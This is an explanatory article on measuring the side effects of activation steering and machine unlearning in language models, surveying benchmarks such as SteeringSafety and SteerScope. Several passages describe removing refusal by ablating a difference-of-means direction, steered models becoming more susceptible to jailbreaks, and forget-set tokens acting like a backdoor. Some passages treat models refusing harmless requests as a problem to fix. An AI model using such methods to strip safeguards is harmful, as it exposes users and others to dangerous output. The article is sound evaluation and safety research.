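# Measuring off-target effects of activation steering and machine unlearning in language models

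## What steering and unlearning change, and what counts as off-target

Activation steering and machine unlearning both change what a trained large language model does. Steering edits the model's internal activations while it runs. It leaves the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, unchanged, so switching the edit off restores the original model. Unlearning changes the weights, usually through a short period of extra training, so that the model no longer has (or at least no longer shows) some chosen knowledge. Researchers have steered models to be more concise, less prone to refuse harmless requests, or more faithful to a document in the prompt. Unlearning usually targets private data, copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

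Activation steering and unlearning tend to change more than they are meant to. The unintended changes are called off-target effects, or side effects. For example, a model steered towards short answers may leave out warnings it would otherwise give, and a model made to unlearn virology may get worse at ordinary medicine. Off-target effects matter most when the edit is meant to make a model safer, because an unnoticed change can defeat that purpose.

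### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $a^{(0)}$ is the input and the last term is the output. The intermediate values $a^{(l)}$ are the activations. The model computes new activations for every token of every prompt, using the same weights each time.

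Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and it carries most of what early layers contribute to later ones. An edit to the residual stream halfway through the model can therefore affect every computation after that point. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene, but it also makes it hard to change only one thing.

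### Adding a direction, removing it, clamping a feature

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as refusal or sentiment corresponds to a direction in activation space. The commonest way to find such a direction is a difference of means, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the recipe for refusal. Collect one set of prompts $P$ that the model ought to refuse and another set $N$ of benign ones. Record the residual stream $h$ at a fixed token position for every prompt, average each set, and subtract:

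$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

Features that vary in the same way within both sets roughly cancel, while systematic differences between the sets remain, including unintended ones. If the prompts in $P$ are also longer or mention chemistry more often, $v$ will partly encode length or chemistry. So $v$ can already contain a source of off-target effects before it is used for steering.

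To steer, one adds the vector back in while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength of the edit. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. People often scale $v$ to length one first. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They also multiply by a factor that makes strengths comparable across layers, and apply the edit at every token of the prompt and answer.

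A line of algebra shows how the edit can leak. Suppose some later computation depends on a different property, which the model represents along a unit direction $u$. After steering, the value along $u$ is

$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h + \alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

The other property stays unchanged only if $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal. With an overlap of 0.2 and a coefficient of 10, it moves by 2 units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes networks as representing more features than they have dimensions. If they do, overlap is hard to avoid, because a space has room for only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions. Even orthogonality at the edited layer would not guarantee that the other property stays unchanged in the output, because the layers above are nonlinear.

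Directional ablation is the variant that removes a direction. With $\hat v$ for the unit-length vector,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes however much of $\hat v$ each activation contains. This sets the component along $\hat v$ to zero, which may not be a neutral value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the projected vector is not guaranteed to land anywhere meaningful in activation space. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablating the refusal direction produced nonsense.

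The remaining variant gets its directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few parts out of a very large stock:

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature and each $f_i(h) \ge 0$ is how active that feature is. The training objective penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Clamping a feature means holding $f_i$ at a chosen value $c$ whatever the input. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers clamped it at ten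 times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

If the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in place, clamping comes to

$$h' = h + (c - f_i(h))\, d_i$$

which is ordinary steering with a coefficient that adjusts itself to the input. The condition matters. The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves room for a good deal that they missed. Feeding the bare reconstruction to the next layer would alter the model before anyone had touched a feature.

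### Unlearning as a two-part objective

An unlearning experiment starts from two collections of data. The forget set holds what the model should lose, the retain set stands in for what it should keep, and the extra training minimises a weighted sum of two losses. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_r\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

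Methods differ mainly in the forget term. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally lowers the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token; gradient ascent raises it on the forget set while the retain term keeps it low elsewhere:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\, \text{CE}(\text{forget}), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so this objective always rewards further damage, and the experimenter has to decide when to stop. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, use a version that weights confidently predicted tokens more heavily. They stop once the loss on biology text slightly exceeds that of a model trained without the biology articles. They reason that any further rise in loss reflects a broken model rather than missing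 biology knowledge.

Representation misdirection works on activations. In its best-known form, RMU, the forget term pulls the activations $z$ on forget data towards a random vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and the retain term holds activations on retain data where they were in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert z - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert z - z_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$$

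This kind of unlearning closely resembles steering. In one variant that Dang and colleagues study, the training target on forget data is $z_{\text{orig}} + c\,v$, where $v$ is the direction of some concept. Steering uses the same equation, but unlearning trains the shift into the weights and tries to limit it to inputs that resemble the forget set.

The retain term protects performance only on material the retain set covers. Wybitul and colleagues divide Wikipedia articles into three sets: a forget set on biology, a retain set on unrelated topics, and an adjacent set on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which they use only for evaluation. Spillover is greater on the adjacent set than on the retain set.

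The same experiment is the most direct test so far of the idea that shared internal structure causes the damage. The researchers trained six models (254 million parameters each) on the same data, but confined what the models learned from biology articles to a small block of parameters for a different share of the training in each. Models with more of this training represented biology more separately from everything else. When all six were put through three unlearning methods, the best-separated models lost roughly four times less on the retain set than the most entangled model at equal forgetting under two methods, including RMU. Under the third, they lost about 1.3 times less, with overlapping error bars. The data and unlearning algorithm were the same in each comparison, so the difference has to come from the models. However, the researchers acknowledge that the special training may have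 altered other properties of the models too, and 254 million parameters is very small by current standards.

### The stated target decides what is off-target

For any outcome $m$ that one can score, such as accuracy on a test or the share of harmful requests refused, Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, compare the edited model $M'$ with the unedited model $M$:

$$\Delta = m(M') - m(M)$$

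$\Delta$ is the target effect if $m$ belongs to the stated target of the edit, and an off-target effect otherwise, whether or not it is welcome. Specificity is the degree to which an edit changes only its target.

The subtraction measures a change, but researchers have to decide which outcomes belong to the target, and that can be surprisingly hard. One example is the instruction "be concise", which *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested with plain prompts and no steering. Three models answered the same conversation openers with and without a request for a given style, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, also judged which answer in each pair showed a given trait more strongly. Answers written to be concise won 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no effect.

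Shorter answers are the intended effect of "be concise". Less detail is harder to classify. It is hard to halve an answer without losing detail, so the loss looks like part of the target, unless the user wanted the same content in fewer words. Seeming less expert looks more like a side effect, since experts can be brief, but if the judge takes detail as a sign of expertise, the two findings partly overlap. Cho and colleagues concede that "unintended" is inherently subjective. They count a drop in a trait as a side effect when the trait ideally should have held steady or risen, which requires a judgement about what users want.

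The problem gets worse as a study measures more outcomes. Ong and colleagues score 67 behaviours, including concision and depth of explanation, so a vector that makes answers concise, as intended, will also register a side effect on depth. Similarly, in unlearning, losing knowledge of how inheritance works is an intended effect if the target is "biology", but damage if the target is "biology that helps someone build a weapon". Before seeing any results, experimenters can write down the target and the related behaviours that should survive, which at least prevents them from changing what counts as off-target afterwards.

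### Four kinds of off-target effect

General damage is the loss of fluency or of abilities unrelated to the target. The collapse into nonsense after ablation is an extreme case. In a milder case, from a steering benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, instruction following fell steadily as steering got stronger, for every method tested. Most published steering evaluations that check for side effects check for general damage.

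Changes in related behaviours are easier to miss, because they can occur while the model's test scores and fluency stay the same. Goyal and Daumé give the example of steering a model to rely on a document in the prompt over what it learned in training. The related behaviour to check is whether the model still answers correctly when the prompt contains no document.

Changes in safety behaviour deserve separate treatment because of the harm they can cause. Many models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce these refusals, but the steered model may also comply with requests that really are dangerous.

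Some changes appear only on some inputs, and an average over ordinary prompts can hide them completely. When Goyal and Daumé steered models away from needless refusals, the models still mostly refused plainly worded harmful requests, but they complied substantially more often than before under jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single token from the forget set, in an otherwise ordinary question, can make an unlearned model misbehave. They compare the effect to a backdoor, because training has linked those tokens to the scrambled activations, and the link holds wherever the tokens appear.

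Earlier studies summarised in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that even a steering vector's target effect varies with the input and the wording of the prompt, and sometimes runs opposite to the intended direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work that found whole concepts to be "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector has the reverse of its intended effect. For SAE features, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) therefore separately measures whether the effect of steering keeps the same direction across contexts and how widely and strongly steering disturbs other features.

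The four kinds overlap. The jailbreak result, for example, is a change in safety behaviour that appears only on some inputs, so a safety test that used only plain requests would have missed it.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter steers a model towards short answers and defines the target as "answers under 100 words". For each of four behaviours, she gives 400 prompts to the unsteered model and 400 different prompts from the same mix to the steered one. The numbers are invented.

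| Behaviour | Before | After | Change (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is under 100 words | 30% | 78% | +48 | 3.1 | +42 to +54 | Target |
| Factual answer is correct | 71% | 69% | −2 | 3.2 | −8 to +4 | Off-target, unclear |
| Answer mentions a relevant risk | 62% | 41% | −21 | 3.5 | −28 to −14 | Off-target |
| Model refuses a harmful request | 94% | 89% | −5 | 2.0 | −9 to −1 | Off-target |

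The standard error says how much the change would wobble if she repeated the test with new prompts. For shares $p_0$ before and $p_1$ after, with $n$ prompts each, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

and the interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Giving both models the same prompts and working with the difference on each prompt would usually shrink it.

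The target effect and the drop in warnings are both clear, although the drop would count as a success if the target had been stated as "leave out whatever the user did not ask for". The accuracy row is compatible with anything from no change to a loss of 8 points, so it doesn't rule out a side effect. If the true loss is 2 points, the experimenter would need about 4,000 prompts per model for the interval to exclude zero.

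The drop in refusals is barely statistically significant, and how much to believe it depends on how many other outcomes she looked at. With 66 off-target outcomes and no real effects, about three would be significant at the 95% level by chance. Ong and colleagues test 66 outcomes and apply a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the effects they report.

The refusal row is also an average, so it can obscure a large drop on one kind of prompt. Suppose 320 of the 400 harmful requests were plainly worded and 80 were wrapped in a role-play. Refusals fell from 304 to 303 on the plain requests and from 72 to 53 on the role-play ones. The overall refusal rate would then drop by 5 points, almost entirely because the rate on role-play requests dropped by 24 points.

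### What a measurement has to settle

Experimenters can't test every outcome, so they have to choose which ones to test before running an experiment, and they will miss effects on the rest. The steering benchmark in the survey by Shi and colleagues scores fluency, instruction following and the presence of the intended concept, so a vector that also introduced an unrelated concept could go undetected.

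An edited model can be compared with three baselines. Comparing it with the unedited model gives the size of the change. Measuring how much the unedited model varies across prompts and repeated samples can show whether a change of that size is unusual. Comparing the edit with another way of reaching the same target, such as prompting, shows whether the other method would have caused less off-target change. For example, simply asking a model to be brief already makes it seem less expert, so part of a concision vector's effect on perceived expertise may come from concision itself, however it is produced.

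Researchers also need to show that the chosen direction caused the effect, since any sufficiently large change to the activations might have done the same. To rule that out, they apply a control vector, which is a random or unrelated direction at matched strength. Joshi and colleagues argue that an intervention supports a claim about what that edit did to that metric on the prompts tested, but does not by itself show that the direction is the model's mechanism for the behaviour or that the result will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

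Two unlearned models can score almost the same on the usual tests and still differ widely on another task. In 2026 experiments, Dang and colleagues made the model Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, once by pushing activations along a random vector and once along a vector pointing from negative to positive sentiment. The random-vector and sentiment-vector models answered 25.4% and 26.5% of the hazardous questions correctly, close to guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test, and scored 55.8% and 54.8% on a test of general knowledge. When labeling negative film reviews, the original model got 82.5% right, the random-vector model 77.1%, and the sentiment-vector model 43.9%.

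## Test batteries for steered models

Dang and colleagues looked at film reviews because one of their two vectors encoded sentiment. Usually, though, nobody knows beforehand where an edit will do damage. Researchers therefore use a test battery, a fixed collection of tests mostly outside the edit's target, and compare the model's scores with and without the edit.

The procedure for steering is roughly as follows. The researchers pick a target, such as fewer made-up facts, and split their examples for it into three parts. They compute the steering vector from the training part, try it at various layers and strengths on the validation part, and keep the best setting. They then run the steered and unsteered models on the test part to measure the target effect, and on all the other tests to measure the off-target effects. Last, they combine the off-target changes into a few summary numbers. Using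 separate validation data helps avoid overstating the target effect, because the best of many settings nearly always looks better on the data used to select it than on new data.

### Nine kinds of safety test

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a battery from 18 datasets, which they sort into nine "perspectives" on safety.

| Perspective | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
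| Refusal | Compliance with plainly harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyping in multiple-choice questions |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that contradict a document in the prompt |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Made-up facts when there is no document |
| Social behaviours | Flattery, brand favouritism, claims to human traits, prolonging the conversation |
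| Reasoning | Simple and expert-level multiple-choice questions, and questions on long documents |
| Epistemic integrity | Belief in common misconceptions; quietly altering an opinion when asked to rephrase it |
| Normative judgement | Moral choices in short dilemmas; agreement with left- or right-leaning statements |

Siu and colleagues steered three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) towards five targets: less refusal, and less of each kind of bias and hallucination. Removing refusal makes a model less safe, but researchers use some of these methods mostly for that purpose, and it shows how easily someone could remove a safeguard. They did not steer towards more refusal because adding the refusal vector tends to make a model refuse everything, and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

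Let $y_d$ be the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, between 0 and 1, and $y'_d$ the steered model's score. With $T$ for the target datasets and $O$ for all the others, the two summary measures are

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d} \qquad \text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. A rise from 60% to 70% and a rise from 90% to 92.5% both close a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Entanglement is the typical size of the change, in percentage points, on everything that steering did not target. Siu and colleagues chose not to scale it the same way, because a one-point change on a dataset with a 99% baseline would then count as much as a change from 0% to 100% on another.

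Squaring the changes removes their sign, so an unplanned improvement counts as much as an unplanned loss. Very different patterns can also produce the same number. With 16 off-target datasets, a 40-point change on one and no change on the rest gives an entanglement of 10%, as does a 10-point change on all 16.

The battery compares five methods. DIM ablates a difference-of-means direction throughout the model. ACE ablates the same kind of direction at one layer, but sets the activation's component along it to the average on the negative examples instead of to zero. The other three methods add a vector. CAA computes a difference of means from two-choice questions and adds it only at tokens after the user's instruction. PCA uses the direction along which the activations vary most. LAT uses the direction along which the differences between randomly paired activations vary most, and adds such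 directions at several layers.

To choose a setting, the researchers tried every second layer between a quarter and four-fifths of the way through the model and, for the additive methods, whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. They discarded any setting that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) of more than 0.1. Their main results therefore describe only vectors that passed this check for gross damage. Without the filter, steering worked better on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

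| Result | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal by ACE and DIM | Below the other two | Over 50% effective | Over 50% effective |
| Reducing extrinsic hallucination | Almost no effect | Accuracy up by roughly half with CAA and PCA | Almost no effect |
| Entanglement on social behaviours and normative judgement | About 5% | Over 10% | About 5% |
| Entanglement on reasoning | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
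| Effectiveness divided by entanglement: ACE on refusal | 5.96 | 7.91 | 9.68 |
| The same ratio: PCA on hallucination | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| The same ratio: LAT on bias | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

Removing refusal also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. Scores on social behaviours fell by up to 76%, and scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Morality and explicit bias got much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen. Removing refusal did not necessarily make a model more toxic in other ways.

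Steering toward a harmless-sounding target can also weaken safeguards. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to stop contradicting documents, the model became partly jailbroken, less moral and far more biased in its explicit judgements. This happened even with conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference direction. Conditional steering usually reduced entanglement with little loss of effectiveness. It did badly on bias because the bias questions were so similar to the ordinary instructions used for calibration that the method applied the vector at the wrong times.

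The ratios in the table are a poor guide by themselves. LAT on bias in Qwen has a high ratio (8.37, close to the 9.68 for ACE on refusal) because it changed little else. No bias intervention reached even 20% effectiveness, so LAT would not help someone who needs a large reduction in bias.

Sampling noise may also inflate some of the entanglement figures, because errors are squared and so don't cancel out as they would in a plain average. The social-behaviour tests have about 110 prompts each, while the two main reasoning tests have 448 and 500, so noise on the social tests should be roughly twice as large, other things being equal. That could explain part of the gap between under 2% and about 5%, but it can hardly explain the figures above 10% on Llama or individual losses of up to 76%.

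Siu and colleagues do not claim to know why each method has its particular off-target effects. A difference of means may suit refusal because refused and answered prompts separate cleanly along one line, while methods based on variance may capture more diffuse concepts along with unrelated variation. Their data are consistent with both explanations, but also with others.

### Damage that appears only under pressure

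The refusal test in *SteeringSafety* uses plainly harmful requests, so it would miss the kind of weakness to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found. They evaluate three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviours close to the target, and robust specificity means that it still does so on unusual or adversarial inputs.

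They applied the scheme to two targets, needless refusals and answers that ignore a document in the prompt.

| Kind of specificity | Steering against needless refusal | Steering towards the document |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency, general knowledge, school mathematics | The same |
| Control | Still refuses harmful requests | Still answers correctly with no document |
| Robust | Still refuses harmful requests with a jailbreak in front | Still ignores irrelevant or misleading text |

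Five steering methods, tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters, achieved both targets and largely preserved general and control specificity. They did not preserve robust specificity in either case. Besides the jailbreak result, the models steered towards documents became easier to distract with irrelevant documents.

The steered models became significantly more vulnerable to jailbreaks even when the vectors were built to protect genuine refusal. One of the five methods, partial orthogonalisation, finds one direction for needless refusal and another for genuine refusal, then removes from the first whatever overlaps with the second. Goyal and Daumé also adapted the other four methods to account for genuine refusal. A likely reason for the increased vulnerability is that protection learned from plain harmful requests covers only the activations those requests produce, and jailbreaks produce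 different ones.

Few earlier studies could have found this. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of general abilities and two included at least a partial test of neighbouring behaviour, but none tested neighbouring behaviour under attack. Yang, Jiang and colleagues cite several studies, including a 2026 safety analysis of steering vectors by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, that together report changes in output quality, bias, refusal and susceptibility to jailbreaks.

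### Is steering better than asking?

Developers can also change a model's behavior with a prompt, and if a prompt achieves the same target with less damage, a steering vector needs some other justification. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compares steering with prompting using a suite called SteerScope. It tests 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

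The targets were 500 concepts that the model should express in its answers. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of responses to the same instruction, one expressing the concept and one avoiding it, and the steering methods were trained on these pairs. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded how clearly each steered answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

Eleven measures track side effects. The same judge grades fluency and relevance to the user's instruction, again from 0 to 2. Four benchmarks cover general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions, and a fifth covers truthfulness. Two scores measure social bias, one on questions that give enough information to answer and one on questions that don't. The last two measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

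To put these on one scale, Yang and colleagues divide each change by the range of the measure, $s_j$, which is 2 for the judge's grades and 1 for the rest. For a measure $x_j$ where higher is better, the damage at steering strength $\alpha$ is

$$d_j(\alpha) = \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

They reverse the sign where lower is better, so a positive value always means damage. The composite is a plain average over the eleven:

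$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j(\alpha)$$

A composite of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their range. Unlike entanglement in *SteeringSafety*, this composite keeps the sign of each change, so improvements offset damage. If one measure worsened by 0.4, another improved by 0.4 and the other nine did not change, the composite would be zero, while the entanglement formula would give 0.17.

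Most methods have a strength setting, and Yang and colleagues tried up to 14 values of it. This gives each method a curve of side effects against target effect, which is fairer than comparing methods at one arbitrary strength. On most curves, side effects rose with the target effect.

On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused larger composite side effects. The prompts were short instructions that a language model wrote for each concept. The strongest competitor to prompting was A-PSR, which adds learned directions at every layer and varies their strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

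Results on a subset of 50 concepts show the trade-off. The figures below are changes on the 0-to-2 scale for English prompts, with each method at the strength that gave the best overall grades.

| Method | Model | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 2B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 2B | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
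| Difference of means | 2B | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Prompt written for each concept | 9B | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 9B | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 9B | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of means | 9B | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than the tailored prompt but gave less relevant answers, so someone who wants the strongest possible effect might still prefer it. The plain difference of means produced less of the intended effect and more damage than the tailored prompt on both models. Methods that learned their edit by gradient training did better than methods that computed a direction from the activations. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training provides feedback on how the edit changes behaviour, while averaging activations does not.

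The choice of layer may have hurt some methods. Every method that edits a single layer used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Yang and colleagues picked layer 20 to match the original set-ups of three of the learned methods. *SteeringSafety* searched for a good layer each time. A difference of means might do better at another layer, although it would have to improve a lot to catch up.

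The composite also counts some loss of relevance as damage, even though the researchers asked for it. The template that produced the tailored prompts requires content about the concept even where it seems out of context, and the fixed prompt requires it even where it makes no sense. Goyal and Daumé make a related objection to AxBench, the earlier benchmark that supplied these templates. They argue that when the goal is to insert a concept regardless of the question, it is unclear what the edit should leave unchanged.

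SteerScope also reported a milder version of the jailbreak result. Yang and colleagues built the vectors as before but tested them on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. Target effects mostly carried over, but side effects grew. On the 2B model, difference-of-means steering still raised concept expression by 0.31, but its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 reduced relevance more in the new languages, and nine reduced fluency more.

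### Auto Steer and the problem of unequal effects

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a description such as "be funny" into an edit of SAE features. Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that best separate them, and works out a value for each feature.

The researchers chose 14 styles and 171 multiple-choice questions, three from each of the 57 subjects in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. Llama-8B and Llama-70B answered every question in every style under four conditions, reasoning step by step before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini graded each response on its coherence and on how well it showed the requested style.

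| Model and measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: style | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: style | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance, but on the 70B model it raised the style score by only 0.02, against 0.48 for Auto Steer. Prompting preserved accuracy there, but a prompt that barely changes the behaviour will have few side effects. To compare the methods fairly, one would have to weaken Auto Steer or strengthen the prompt until both changed the style by the same amount.

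The combined condition, which adds a prompt to the Auto Steer edit, gives better evidence against Auto Steer. On the 8B model, it produced more of the requested style, more correct answers and slightly better coherence than Auto Steer alone. If accuracy fell simply because the style was stronger, the combination should have been less accurate. This supports Sprejer and colleagues' view that the damage comes mostly from how the tool edits the activations. It doesn't show how much a prompt alone would reduce performance if it changed the style that much.

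The averages also hide large differences between styles. The unsteered models scored 1.0 for humour but 4.9 for "professional", because answers to academic questions are already formal, so steering could raise the "professional" score only slightly. On the 8B model, steering towards a concise style left accuracy at 60.8%, but steering towards an educational and accessible style cut it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing on a four-choice test. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting, since responses without the required answer tag counted as wrong. However, the tags were mostly missing from incoherent responses, so their absence usually indicated real damage.

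### What an average can hide

Sprejer and colleagues found that style scores clustered at 1 and 5. Steering usually either worked completely or did nothing, so the mean of 3.34 describes few of the responses. A developer who sees only the mean might expect a moderate change in every answer.

An average can also hide inputs that move in the wrong direction. Suppose steering raises a score by one point on 80 prompts and lowers it by one point on 20. The mean change is +0.6, the same as if every prompt had gained 0.6. In 2024, Tan, Chanin and colleagues documented how much the effect of steering depends on the individual input, and later studies have shown that it also depends on the examples used to build the vector. When Yang and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors for the 2B model from five different sets of 24 examples per concept, the overall grade improved by 0.03 on average,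 but the typical spread between sets was 0.04. For many concepts, the choice of examples could therefore decide whether steering helped or hurt. Reporting the share of inputs that got worse alongside the mean would reveal such problems.

Opposite changes can cancel across models too. In *SteeringSafety*, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left, by as much as 28% in one setting, and Llama's to the right, by as much as 25% in another. A signed average of those two extremes would be close to zero, even though both shifts are large. Siu and colleagues avoid this cancellation by squaring the changes. Squaring removes the direction, so they report it separately for each model.

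Perhaps the most misleading result is a score that improves because the model has broken. On the social-bias questions in SteerScope, a model that picked answers at random would favour no group, so its bias score would be near zero and would look like an improvement. *SteeringSafety* draws on the same question set but scores accuracy, which random answers would lower. Refusal measures have a similar weakness. An incoherent reply to a harmful request contains no usable instructions, so a judge of harmfulness will probably rate it as safe. A check that only looks for stock refusal phrases will instead count it as compliance. Goyal and Daumé report both kinds of measure for refusal, and a large disagreement between them would be a reason to read the outputs.

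### Weights, judges and missing outcomes

SteerScope's composite weights its eleven measures equally, which is still a choice. Four of the measures concern abilities and only one concerns compliance with harmful requests. If a steering vector raised that compliance rate by 33 percentage points and changed nothing else, the composite would rise by just 0.03, though many developers would reject the vector immediately.

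Yang and colleagues tested how much their conclusion depends on the weights. They drew a million random sets of weights that add up to one, recomputed every composite, and checked whether any other method had both a stronger target effect and fewer side effects than prompting. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no method did in 99.83% of draws on the 2B model and 99.92% on the 9B model. When they drew sets that put nearly all the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The result therefore does not depend on equal weighting. Someone who cares about only one or two outcomes will still learn more from those measures directly, because methods that did well on most measures did not reliably do well on, for example, refusals of harmless requests.

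Reweighting cannot help with unmeasured outcomes. SteerScope does not test sycophancy, one of the behaviours that worsened most consistently in *SteeringSafety* when the target was refusal. Ong and colleagues' list of 67 behaviours is broader but still incomplete.

The format of a test matters as well as its subject. Steering appeared to have almost no effect on reasoning in *SteeringSafety*, whereas Sprejer and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-8B's accuracy by 18 points. The two studies used different methods, and *SteeringSafety* excluded its most disruptive settings. *SteeringSafety* also required models to answer immediately, within 64 tokens, while Sprejer and colleagues asked for reasoning first. A long answer gives a steered model many more chances to make errors, and each error becomes part of the text it continues from. *SteeringSafety* acknowledges that short answers may miss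 some of a model's behavior and names reasoning models as a natural next step.

Errors by the language-model judges distort results in a way that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a judge detects a behaviour with probability $a$ when it is present and wrongly reports it with probability $b$ when it is absent. If the true share of responses with the behaviour changes by $\Delta$, the measured share changes by

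$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (a - b)\,\Delta$$

With $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.15$, a true change of 20 points appears as 15. An unreliable judge therefore tends to make side effects look smaller, as long as steering doesn't change $a$ and $b$. But steering may change them, because steered text can be repetitive or strange. If that makes the judge more likely to report the behaviour, the battery will record a false side effect.

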